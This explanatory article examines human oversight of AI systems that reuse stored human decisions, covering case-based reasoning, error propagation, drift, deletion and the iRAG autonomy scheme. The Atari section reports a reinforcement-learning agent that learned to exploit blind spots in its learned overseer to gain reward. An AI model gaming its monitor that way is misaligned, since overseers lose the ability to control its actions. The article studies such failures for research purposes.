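# Human oversight of AI systems that store and reuse resolved cases

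## What is a system that stores and reuses resolved cases?

Many organisations let software settle routine decisions and keep people for the hard ones. A chatbot answers most customers and passes the rest to a person. A fraud screen clears ordinary payments and sends unusual ones to an analyst. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a study of how to divide such work, gives both examples, along with the corporate IT helpdesk. Organisations often make no further use of what the person decided. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) complain in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a proposed standard for joint work by people and AI agents, that organisations record such judgements in chat threads and ticket comments, if at all.

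Some systems store a past situation together with the decision a person made about it. This pair is a *resolved case*, and the searchable collection of such cases is the *case store*. When a new case looks enough like a stored one, the system can *reuse* the stored decision, which means applying it without asking anyone. One human decision can therefore determine the outcome of any number of later cases that no person has seen. The alternative is to *escalate* the new case, which means handing it to a person.

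### One refund request

A hypothetical retailer's refund desk receives 1,000 requests a day. One customer asks for a refund on a kettle 33 days after ordering it. The shop accepts returns only within 30 days of the order, but the courier took a week to deliver the kettle. The system scores each stored case from 0 to 1 for similarity to her request. The best match, a late return by a customer who had forgotten, scores 0.71. The system may reuse a stored case's decision only if the case's score reaches the *similarity threshold*, which the retailer has set at 0.90, so it escalates the request.

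A member of staff reads the request, checks the courier's tracking record and grants a full refund. The system stores the request, the decision and the date. If the retailer is careful, the system also stores the reason for the refund, which is that the courier was late. The following week, another customer returns a toaster on day 34 after a slow delivery. The system gives the kettle case a similarity score of 0.94 and pays the refund within seconds, without anyone at the retailer reading the request.

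The two refunds look alike from outside, but the member of staff checked the tracking record, while the system only compared descriptions. Unless somebody has built that check into the software, the system is relying on the customer's claim that the courier was late in the toaster case.

The stored reason matters too. Shahid and colleagues describe a refund case in which an AI agent proposes a credit above a policy limit and a human reviewer changes the amount, noting the change as a goodwill adjustment. A system that stored the amount without the note would treat this exception as standard practice in later cases.

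### The case-based reasoning cycle

The idea is much older than language models. Case-based reasoning is a branch of AI that grew out of work at Yale in the early 1980s on how earlier situations come to mind when people solve problems. Its first program, CYRUS, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, brought the field's methods together in a cycle of four steps, which remains the standard description:

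1. *Retrieve.* The system picks out the relevant features of the new case, collects the stored cases that pass a similarity threshold, and selects the best of them.
2. *Reuse.* It carries the old solution over to the new case. It can copy the solution as it stands, or adapt it to the differences between the two cases.
3. *Revise.* Someone or something tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails.
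4. *Retain.* The system stores whatever is worth keeping from the episode.

The refund desk copies the solution from an earlier case. Aamodt and Plaza call this a trivial type of reuse, suited to simple classification, where the system treats the differences between two cases as irrelevant. When money or a person's account depends on the answer, the main question is whether those differences are irrelevant.

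The human check can be missing from the third step. Testing a solution means trying it in the real world or asking a teacher, and Aamodt and Plaza note that this is "usually a step outside the CBR system". It can also be slow, as when the result of a medical treatment takes hours or months to show. They write that the system may store the case in the meantime but must mark it as not yet evaluated.

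A person did the revise step for the kettle, but for the toaster the system skipped it, copying the decision and paying. The system can do this because the other three steps work without revision, and run faster. Complaints catch only some of the errors that revision would have caught, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may write in, but one who wrongly gets a refund has no reason to.

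The problem gets worse if the system then stores the toaster as a resolved case. A third request may match the toaster better than the kettle, and the decision on that request would rest on a copy that no person had reviewed. The mark that Aamodt and Plaza ask for distinguishes such copies from cases that a person has reviewed.

*Memento* (2025) describes a language-model agent that follows the same cycle. In each round, the agent picks case $c$ from the memory $M$ in situation $s$ with probability $\mu(c \mid s, M)$. After seeing that case, the model takes action $a$ with probability $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$. The paper labels the second term "Reuse & Revise", so the same model both proposes and revises. The outside check is a numerical reward from the environment, which the agent stores with the situation and action. This is reasonable where the environment can score an answer, but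 a refund desk has no such score.

*Aletheia*, a prototype diagnostic aid for African clinics without internet access (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026), assigns the revise step to the clinician. After each stage, the clinician chooses whether to save the output, correct and save it, or store nothing, with no default option. When a stored assessment comes up again, it includes its date and origin, and the clinician can still ask the model for a fresh one. Reusing an assessment saves 40 to 60 seconds of computing time per stage on a cheap laptop, but it saves little human attention, which is what most businesses want to save.

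### Four ways of reusing a decision

The strictest way to reuse a decision is exact match, which applies it only to an identical item. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, supports exact matching of pictures and videos. An assessor views and grades each file, and software then computes a *hash*, a string of characters that identifies it. Internet companies can block any upload with the same hash without anyone viewing the file again. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports 3,224,085 hashes on the list at the end of 2025. Meta keeps comparable banks of images. Even a tiny edit to a file changes an ordinary hash, so IWF also supplies a "perceptual" format, which tolerates small alterations. Exact match would almost never apply at a refund desk, because customers rarely word their requests identically.

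The refund desk therefore matches cases by similarity. A trained model converts each request into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The desk then compares two cases by measuring how close their lists are, often using the cosine of the angle between the lists treated as vectors, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes using this kind of matching on 400 million advertising images from a 30-day period. A language model reviewed about 400,000 of them for sexual content, and the system copied its labels to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads with a positive label. Because the copied labels came from a model, this is evidence of the technique's reach but tells us little about reusing human judgements. The matching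 can also go wrong, because two refund requests can be about the same thing but differ in the one fact that should decide them.

A third way is to show past cases to a language model as examples and let the model decide. Most work on cases in language-model agents takes this form, according to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026). *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent in commercial use that compares users of TikTok's payment service with people on watchlists. When ARIA is unsure, it sends a question to a compliance expert and stores the answer, which may be a rule, an explanation or a worked case. When a similar case arrives, it gives the model the most relevant stored items. A stored decision is less binding here than at the refund desk,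 because the model may follow the kettle case, set it aside or misread it, and the retailer cannot be sure beforehand which it will do.

The last way is to write a rule from the case, such as "if the courier was late, count the 30 days from delivery". *SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer support at Tencent Cloud, where an AI agent works from files of written guidance. The software uses a simulated customer to replay tickets that human staff had resolved. It compares the agent's answers with what the staff did and revises the guidance where a stable fact is missing or wrong. After four rounds, the agent solved 81.8% of held-out tickets in simulation, up from 30.0%. A person must confirm each revision before it goes live, which Yan and colleagues consider necessary for deployment.

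An advantage of a rule is that a person can read it and object to it. But a rule applies well beyond the case it came from, and repeated rewriting can make it vague. The faults that Yan and colleagues had to repair included concrete values and rules that had turned into vague statements. Ripple-down rules, a technique from the 1980s, keep each rule tied to the case that prompted it.

### Training, and where the person stands

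A stored decision can be used in any of these four ways without changing the model itself. *Supervised training* does change the model. People label examples, and software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers come close to the labels. The developer then usually tests the model on other examples before release.

Aletheia contains both a trained model and a store of resolved cases. Walusimbi and colleagues trained the model on 27,000 examples and held back 3,000 for evaluation. They also tested it on ten clinical cases. Its first guess was right in eight, but they warn that ten cases are too few for a statistically robust result. The case store keeps clinicians' corrections without changing the model's parameters, and the software can repeat a correction word for word the next time the same presentation comes in.

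There are two usual terms for human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person decides each case before anything happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. The kettle case had a human in the loop, but the toaster case had one on the loop only if someone at the retailer actually watches the refunds going out.

In practice, people use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely than these definitions. *ShopEase* (2026), a design for automated customer support, uses the term for a path that handles queries unsuited to automation. He et al. also use it for ARIA. In their trial on 11,846 real cases, the agent asked 3,121 questions when there was no limit on how many it could ask, so it decided at least 8,725 cases, nearly three quarters, without asking a human.

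### Why organisations want reuse, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to use such a system is speed. He and colleagues report that a compliance expert needs about 12 minutes per case, while ARIA takes about 25 seconds when it can ask unlimited questions. ARIA was less accurate than the experts. It found 94.3% of the true watchlist matches and correctly cleared 88.1% of everyone else, so it missed about 9 matches and wrongly flagged nearly 1,400 people. A match normally stops the person from opening an account. The experts scored 100% on both measures, presumably because their own verdicts were used as the correct answers.

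Settling cases faster also lowers costs. If a refund takes a person five minutes, handling 1,000 a day takes more than ten full-time staff. If the case store settles 900 of them, one person can just about handle the rest. Aamodt and Plaza describe a real example at the shipbuilder General Dynamics, where a system reused past solutions to problems with valves and other equipment. It handled 20,000 such problems between December 1990 and September 1991 and cut costs by about 10%, or $240,000. Developing both this system and the rule-based one it replaced had cost $750,000.

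Organisations also want to treat similar cases alike. Two members of staff may disagree about a late kettle, and a customer who hears of it will feel cheated. Translators have for years reused stored translations for speed and consistency, and *DGT-TM*, by Steinberger, Eisele and colleagues, released a large collection of such translations from the European Commission. Precedents also help explain decisions. *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, by Gates and Leake, reports that people find earlier examples a natural way to explain a decision, though showing someone the nearest case may not be enough. But if the refund for the kettle was a mistake, treating the toaster the same way repeats it.

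That is *error propagation*, one of three worries about such systems. The system copies a stored mistake into later decisions, and it may store some of those decisions too. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, cites research in which agents performed worse when their memory grew without restriction, because errors spread through it.

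Another is *drift*, which happens when the cases that arrive or the right decisions for them change over time. Suppose the retailer signs a contract under which the courier compensates customers for late deliveries. The kettle decision is now wrong, yet the next late toaster will still score 0.94 against it, because the score compares only the two requests and the contract appears in neither. Luo and colleagues observe that outdated knowledge in agent memory generally often fails without any overt sign, since it can still look highly relevant.

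The third worry is loss of human control. Once the store settles 900 requests a day, the staff see only the 100 that matched no stored case, and they learn little from those about how well the other 900 are being handled. They also get less practice, and He and colleagues warn that people who rely on a system like ARIA may lose the skill to make the decisions it depends on.

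## How does reusing decisions differ from supervised training?

Suppose the retailer had no case store and used the kettle decision as a training example instead. The member of staff would do the same work, but the retailer would add the decision to a file of labelled examples and wait until it had enough to justify training, testing and releasing a new version of the model. The toaster request a week later would probably go to a person too, because the model would not have changed yet.

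In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) use notation to distinguish the two approaches. If a system uses a person's correction $a$ to update its parameters $\theta$, its answer to an input $X$ becomes $f_{\theta|a}(X)$, and the person has no direct control over how the correction changes the model. If the system stores corrections in a bank $B$ that people can inspect, its answer is $f_\theta(X, B)$ and the parameters don't change. In one of their examples, a question-answering system wrongly answers that a magnet can pick up a penny. A user points out that copper is not magnetic, and the system stores the remark and answers correctly the next time without any training.

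| | Stored case | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes when a person decides a case | The store gains a record and the model stays the same | The parameters shift a little, together with the effects of all the other examples |
| When the change takes effect | When the next similar case arrives | After the next training run and release |
| Who tests it first | Usually nobody | Usually the developer, on held-back examples |
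| How far one decision reaches | Cases above the similarity threshold, where it can settle the outcome alone | Potentially every case, by an amount that is hard to trace |
| How to undo it | Delete the record and anything copied from it | Retrain without the example, or approximate the result |

Some of these differences are only habits. The retailer could replay last month's requests before adding a new record to the store, much as Yan and colleagues replay old support tickets before revising their written guidance. Supervised training can also respond faster, and Punzi and colleagues describe systems that retrain on human answers as cases arrive, which removes most of the delay. Still, a training run gives the developer a natural time to test, whereas somebody has to set a time to test a case store.

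### The arithmetic of mistakes

Suppose that 10% of the decisions in the store are wrong, that the mistakes fall at random, and that each new request deserves the same yes-or-no answer as the stored cases nearest to it. The refund desk copies the single nearest case, so it is wrong 10% of the time. That is 90 of the 900 requests it settles each day. If it took a majority vote of the five nearest cases, it would go wrong only when at least three of the five were mistaken:

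$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

The error rate falls to about 0.9%, or 8 requests a day.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, proved the general version for yes-or-no decisions in which a fraction $\tau$ of the labels is flipped at random. When the right answers are clear-cut, the error rate from copying the single nearest neighbour settles at $\tau$ as the store grows. With a vote of $k$ neighbours, the wrong labels add at most $2\tau/((1-2\tau)\sqrt{k})$ to the bound on the error, and this term shrinks towards zero as $k$ increases.

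A vote needs enough relevant precedents, and unusual requests, which most need a reliable precedent, have the fewest. The store held no case above the 0.90 threshold when the kettle request arrived, and only one when the toaster request arrived. Waiting for five would require people to decide five requests of each kind instead of one, and lowering the threshold would bring in less similar cases.

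### When the mistakes agree

The 0.9% figure also depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that the 10% of decisions that are wrong all come from one reviewer, who wrongly believes that sale items are non-returnable and has refused every such request. The five nearest cases to a new sale-item request will then all be wrong, and so will the vote. The vote will be right on every other request, so the overall error rate will again be 10%. If half of the mistakes come from this reviewer and the rest are scattered, the vote is wrong about 5.1% of the time, almost entirely on sale items.

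Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, give the example of someone sorting pictures of cats and dogs who marks every poodle as a cat. They tested how labelling mistakes affect training by changing 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A neural network trained on the data still reached about 100% accuracy when the changes were scattered at random, but only about 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar images. They also found that the network's output for an image tends to match the mix of labels among similar training images. Training therefore works roughly like a vote among neighbours, and it also fails when similar examples share the same wrong label.

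A vote can also fail when mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose 60% of one kind of request deserve a refund, and staff wrongly refuse 30% of the deserving ones but never pay an undeserving one. Only 42% of the records will show a refund, so a majority vote will refuse every such request, and counting more cases will not help. Gao and colleagues' theory covers this situation, and their remedy is to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs and correct the borderline votes.

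More recent experiments on trained language models show much the same pattern. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small model on 2,818 examples to route support messages and sort hardware failures. It chose correctly on 86.9% of new items. Making 10% of the training labels wrong at random did not detectably reduce accuracy, and making 20% wrong reduced it by 3.4 percentage points. When the 20% of wrong labels were consistent, each replacing the right option with the one most easily confused with it, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. These are single runs on synthetic data, and they do not separate the effect of consistency from the effect of plausibility. Errors from a misread policy would usually be both consistent and plausible.

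Some models also tolerate wrong labels better than others. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels on positive and negative reviews cut the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2, from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above guessing. The larger Llama-2 still scored 85.1%.

Training does not average out every mistake either. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) cites research showing that models memorise mislabelled examples more strongly than ordinary ones. Memorisation here is measured by how much more likely a model is to give an example's label if that example was in its training data. A model can learn to call one particular picture of a cat a chair, though no model trained without that picture would do so. Similarly, a refund model might handle most late deliveries correctly but still repeat a mistake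 on the exact request it learned the mistake from.

The protection comes from having many independent decisions behind each answer, and a retailer can get some of it from a case store by taking a vote among matching cases. A store can also record who made each decision. According to *REALM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning ignores this information and so learns the errors of weaker annotators. The retailer could require that the five matching cases come from at least three people, which would protect against one confused reviewer but not against a policy document that everyone misread.

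### Is a store easier to oversee?

The usual argument for a case store, that people can read and edit it, is largely right. If a customer complains about a refusal, the retailer can find the stored case behind it, see who decided it and why, and correct it the same afternoon. People cannot trace a trained model's output to a single training example in this way.

People can read any record in the store, but reading all of them takes a lot of time. If people decide 100 escalated requests a day, the store gains 36,500 records a year, which would take about 600 hours to read at a minute each. Even then, the fault may not be visible in any record. The kettle record is correct, and the harm comes when the system matches it to a request from a customer whose courier was on time. The similarity score behind that match comes from a trained embedding model, and nobody can tell from the model's parameters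 why the score is 0.94. To find this kind of error, the retailer has to test the system on new requests, as it would test a trained model.

### Deleting a record, retraining a model

The store's advantage is much clearer when a decision has to be removed. *Designing to Forget* (Zheng, Tai and Yeh, 2026) points out that removing an example from a nearest-neighbour system only means leaving it out of the set that the system searches. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes language models that draw on a searchable store of text, and guarantees that text removed from the store contributes to no later prediction.

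In *Non-Parametric Temporal Adaptation for Hashtag Prediction*, Mireshghallah, Vogler and colleagues (2022) found that deleting tweets from their store and rebuilding its index took minutes on an ordinary processor, while retraining their classifier without those tweets took about a week on one high-end graphics processor. The difference is smaller for small models. Khan and Misri's model needed only 160 rounds of parameter updates on its full training set, so a retailer using something similar could retrain it instead. The guarantee for the store does not cover the embedding model, which Mireshghallah and colleagues trained on older tweets. They advise training it on data that is unlikely to attract deletion requests.

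The difficulty of removing examples from large models has led to a research field called *machine unlearning*. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can locate one training example in a model's parameters and cut it out. The reference method is to train a new model from scratch without the example, which is often prohibitively expensive. Some methods organise training so that less of it needs repeating. Others adjust the existing parameters to approximate a retrained model, which offers a probabilistic guarantee at best. Checking that a company has removed an example is also a problem, and the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns that providers' honesty is often in doubt.

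As a compromise, Zheng and colleagues tried an image classifier that consults its training examples each time it answers. They could remove an example without changing any parameters, over ten times faster than with existing unlearning methods. The classifier was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary network, scoring 67.1% against 68.9% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

Even perfect removal may not achieve what the retailer wants. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish *untraining*, which removes the influence of particular examples, from *unlearning*, which removes the whole behaviour those examples represent. An untrained model may keep giving the same answer because similar examples remain in its training data. Similarly, if the retailer deletes one wrongly refused sale item from a case store, the next sale-item request will match another of the same reviewer's refusals.

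Deletion also leaves copies behind. Memory software for language-model agents often uses a model to write new memories from old ones. In one run in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), this produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. The same paper reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, one such product, writes the text of each deleted memory into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that deletion in these systems typically changes one copy of a record and leaves summaries made from it intact.

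In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, copied it into a summary, and deleted the original record. A single direct question then recovered the code about two thirds of the time, but never from matched agents that had not seen it. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, they recovered nothing. This relied on a complete log of which summary came from which record. A refund desk that stores the toaster decision as a new case needs the same kind of link back to the kettle decision.

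### When a language model writes the answer

A supervisor who reads the stored cases in a system like ARIA or Memento learns what information the language model had, but not whether the model used it.

Zheng and colleagues found that an image generator meant to use stored pictures learned to ignore them and rely on their category labels, until the researchers shuffled the labels during training. If a model ignores its stored examples entirely, deleting one does not change its output.

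A model that reuses past decisions may copy them too readily or make too little use of them, depending on how it was trained. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports tests of four language models on translation and on turning questions into database queries and other formal representations. Models trained with closely similar examples in their input became more likely to copy the examples' answers, while models trained with random examples gained little from relevant ones. Two systems with identical stores could therefore use the same record quite differently.

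A correct answer also does not show whether the model used the stored record. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) notes that when training rewards correct answers, the reward is the same whether the model used the supplied text or relied on what it had memorised. A more informative check is to remove the record, run the case again several times, and see whether the answer changes. This takes more work than reading the record, and the result holds only for the case tested.

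### The Atari experiment of 2017

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment in which a trained classifier took over from a human overseer. They wanted to train a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, to play Atari games without ever causing an outcome they had defined as a catastrophe. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame, blocked dangerous moves and substituted safe ones. The researchers trained the classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these interventions, and it then oversaw the agent alone for 12 to 24 hours.

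The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The overseen agents had no catastrophes in either game, while agents without oversight had more than ten thousand in each. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight only reduced deaths, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

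Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and the agent could benefit from them. By dying at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. Trial and error therefore favoured any way of dying that the Blocker failed to recognise. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths stayed rare for most of training, then climbed after 16 million frames. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this position looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. Under their scheme, the person leaves once the Blocker does well on held-back examples, but those examples were collected while the person was watching, so they cannot include tricks the agent discovers later.

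Some labels were also wrong. The researchers went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The researchers could therefore inspect their training examples just as they could inspect a case store, but each correction took effect only after retraining.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues doubted that the method would scale. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempted catastrophe every 166 frames, so collecting 120 attempts took about four hours. If the agent had attempted one only every 100,000 frames, collecting 120 would have taken 110 days. The shorter conference version, *Trial without Error* (2018), leaves out Road Runner and is more optimistic. It compares 4 hours of labelling in Space Invaders with 125 hours for watching the whole training run, though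 its own figures of 40,000 labelled frames out of 5 million imply 500 hours.

In the 2017 design, the person left permanently. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back for unfamiliar situations, and separate research on *learning to defer* has since produced methods for choosing between person and machine case by case. In a common version that Punzi and colleagues describe, the model scores each possible answer and the option of asking a person. Training raises the score of asking on examples where the person's answer was right, and the system defers whenever asking scores at least as high as every other option. For every training example, most of these methods need both the correct answer and a human answer, ideally from the person who will later take the deferred cases. The machine alone decides when to defer, so no person sees a case it wrongly rates as easy unless the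 case falls in a random sample that people also check.

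## When should the system stop asking, and what if the right answer changes?

The simplest rule lets a system stop asking people once its answers match theirs often enough. This rule assumes that past agreement predicts future agreement, so it fails when the requests or the right answers change. Once the system has stopped asking, people may not notice the failure for a long time.

### How a store goes out of date

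Punzi and colleagues list drift, which they call data shift, among the things that people overseeing a model commonly monitor. A refund desk can face at least three kinds of drift.

Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture, and customers want to return half-assembled wardrobes. If no stored case scores 0.90 or more, these new requests go to staff, as they should. New requests are dangerous when they resemble old ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how memory can lead agents into unsafe behaviour, includes an agent that has stored full refunds for lost parcels and offers the same to customers who signed for their goods.

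The policy can also change. If the retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, every stored approval of a return on day 20 becomes a bad precedent, although it was correct at the time. Punzi and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where platforms often update their guidelines, so a message that is acceptable one month may not be the next.

Finally, the same words can come to mean something else. Suppose the courier used to mark a parcel "delivered" when the customer took it, and now does so when the driver leaves it in a locker. A customer who writes "it's marked delivered but I don't have it" used to be reporting a probable theft, but now probably hasn't been to the locker yet. Software has the same problem. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that in Todoist, a task-list app, the number 1 marks the highest priority in some interfaces and 4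 does in others.

### Why the store gives no warning

Requests about unfamiliar products tend to get lower similarity scores, so at least some of them reach staff. A new policy or a new meaning does not change the scores.

Reuse also removes the evidence that something has changed. When staff decided every request, a new policy would soon show up in the records, because this week's refusals would contradict last week's approvals. Once the system settles late deliveries on its own, staff no longer make the decisions that would contradict the old ones. The only new records are further approvals, so the outdated practice looks better supported every day. This is one effect of *selective feedback*, in which human judgements exist only for the cases the system sends to people.

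Even when news of a change reaches the system, the old record may stay the same. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly invalidates something a user said earlier. In one, the user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, from early 2026, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, one of the memory systems they tested, processed new evidence. Its search found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

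The wording of a question also matters. For changes to a single fact, such as where the user lives, the best model answered correctly 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question assumed that it did. Customers often make requests that assume a policy still holds, such as "You refund late deliveries, so please refund mine."

### iRAG: a system that earns its autonomy

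Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, describe iRAG, a system with one rule for when to stop asking and another for old cases. It starts with an empty case store and a language model that is never trained further. After each case, it stores the request and the final decision. For a new case, it retrieves up to five similar records, and the model drafts an answer from them or abstains if they contain too little evidence.

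Because the answers are free text, a second call to a language model judges whether a draft *covers* the person's decision, meaning that it states or implies everything in that decision without contradicting it or adding claims. A running score of these comparisons, from 0 to 1, determines which of three states the system is in:

1. *Silent observer.* The person decides every case and never sees the model's draft. The system moves on when it has made 30 comparisons and the score is above 0.70.
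2. *Challenger.* The person still decides first. If the draft disagrees, the system shows it to the person along with the precedents behind it, and the person can change the decision or keep it. The system goes back to observing if the score drops below 0.55, and becomes autonomous if it rises above 0.80.
3. *Autonomous decider.* The model's answer is final, and a person decides only when the model abstains. People can still review and overturn decisions. If the score falls below 0.55 after somebody flags an error, the system returns to silent observation.

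The gap between 0.55 and 0.70 keeps the system from switching back and forth after a single disagreement. A person can also grant or revoke autonomy regardless of the score.

If a staff member refuses the toaster refund while the system is a challenger, the screen would show them the kettle case. They could then agree that the two cases are alike, or notice that nobody has checked the toaster's tracking record.

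### The fading accuracy score

The score comes from an earlier design, BRIDGET, which Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, proposed but did not test. It is an average in which recent comparisons count for more. If $\delta_k$ is 1 when the $k$-th comparison found agreement and 0 when it did not, the score after $v$ comparisons is

$$\text{FEA}_v = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{v-k}\,\delta_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{v} \lambda^{v-k}}$$

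where FEA stands for *fading empirical accuracy* and $\lambda$ is a fading factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the results so far are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. With a fading factor of 0.9, the score is

$$\frac{0.9^4 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^2 + 0 + 1}{0.9^4 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^2 + 0.9 + 1} = \frac{3.195}{4.095} \approx 0.78$$

Without fading ($\lambda = 1$), the score is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. The faded score is lower because the disagreement is recent. If the disagreement had come first, the faded score would have been 0.84.

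A threshold of 0.80 is fairly lenient, because the system can act alone while about one in five of its recent answers still differs from the person's. At a desk where the system settles 900 requests a day, staff would have decided around 180 of them differently, though they would have been wrong in some of those cases.

The comparison also uses the person's final decision, after any change of mind. If the system challenges a refusal and the person gives in, the score goes up. A tired employee who accepts every suggestion therefore moves the system closer to acting without asking, whether or not the suggestions are good.

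The weakest point comes after the system becomes autonomous. Its decisions no longer have a human answer to compare with, so the score changes only when somebody flags a mistake. Mazzoni and Failla used a fading factor of 0.99861, which halves the weight of a comparison after about 500 further comparisons. If the score is 0.80 after a very long record, each flagged mistake multiplies it by 0.99861, so people would have to flag 270 mistakes before it fell below 0.55. Finding that many would be slow because customers who wrongly receive refunds rarely complain.

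BRIDGET partly addressed this. In its machine-led phase, it returned randomly chosen cases to the person, as well as those where the model was uncertain, and used the answers to update the score. iRAG's autonomous state has no random check. Mazzoni and Failla acknowledge that the score can become outdated and say it needs periodic review if it is to justify continued autonomy.

### Discounting old cases

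iRAG uses a similar fading factor when it searches the case store. If the store holds $m$ records, the $j$-th record's rank for a new case $i$ depends on

$$S_{i,j} = \max(0, c_{i,j}) \cdot \lambda_{\text{RAG}}^{\,m-j}$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between the two requests. The exponent $m-j$ is the number of records added since. A record must also have an undiscounted similarity of at least 0.7 (in the experiment), so a recent but irrelevant case can't get in. An old record never disappears, and the system can still find it if nothing newer is relevant.

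With a factor of 0.99861, the kettle case's similarity of 0.94 to the toaster request shrinks to 0.47 after 500 more records. After only 202, it falls behind a new case with a similarity of 0.71. iRAG adds a record for every request it handles, so a desk with 1,000 requests a day would add those 202 records in less than five hours. The retailer would choose a slower rate, but the kettle decision would still lose weight because customers had asked about other things, not because anything about late deliveries had changed.

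Once the system is autonomous, it stores its own decisions in the same way as human ones, each with a new place in the sequence. If it copies the kettle decision to the toaster today, the copy counts as new evidence, even if the policy changed last month. Discounting records by age therefore works only if newer records contain newer human judgements.

### The experiment with 2,000 support tickets

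Mazzoni and Failla tested iRAG on 2,000 synthetic support tickets for a fictional business software product, in four quarters of 500. In each quarter after the first, either 10% or 40% of tickets closely resembled earlier ones whose correct answer had changed with a new release.

Three simulated employees handled the tickets that went to people. The "CEO" was always right. A domain expert was reliable on billing. An intern was reliable on easy tickets but gave the previous quarter's answer whenever the answer had changed. The CEO handled the whole first quarter, the first 100 tickets of each later quarter, and many of the difficult tickets in between. If the system was autonomous when a quarter began, it became a challenger again.

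Mazzoni and Failla compared iRAG with a simpler system that had the same store, abstentions and periods of CEO review, but no states and no score. Outside the CEO periods, the simpler system's model decided every ticket on which it didn't abstain. They ran iRAG with and without each kind of fading, ten times per combination. The ranges in the table cover the versions with and without a fading accuracy score.

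| | Simpler system | iRAG, old cases at full weight | iRAG, old cases discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% of later tickets changed** | | | |
| Final error | 5.5% | 5.5–5.8% | 7.0–7.6% |
| Error on changed tickets | 31.7% | 34.1% | 25.2–26.2% |
| Error on unchanged tickets | 3.4% | 3.2–3.5% | 5.5–6.1% |
| Tickets the model settled | – | 51–56% | 36–43% |
| **40% of later tickets changed** | | | |
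| Final error | 14.0% | 9.5–10.4% | 9.6–10.5% |
| Error on changed tickets | 28.5% | 25.5–27.1% | 22.9–23.3% |
| Error on unchanged tickets | 7.8% | 2.7–3.2% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Tickets the model settled | 60% | 26–32% | 27–36% |

When little changed, iRAG did about as well as the simpler system at best, and worse when it discounted old cases. When a lot changed, every version of iRAG was clearly better, but people had to handle about seven more tickets for each error it avoided. At five minutes a ticket, that is over half an hour of staff time per error, which may be too much for a small refund but worthwhile for a decision to close someone's account.

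Discounting old cases reduced errors on changed tickets but increased them on unchanged ones. At the low level of drift, it prevented 12 or 13 errors per run and caused 43 to 49. At the high level, it prevented 16 to 23 and caused 18 to 26. On these figures, discounting would be worthwhile only if the share of tickets with a new correct answer reached somewhere between a quarter and a third, assuming that all errors are equally serious. Even with discounting, the final answer was wrong on more than a fifth of the changed tickets.

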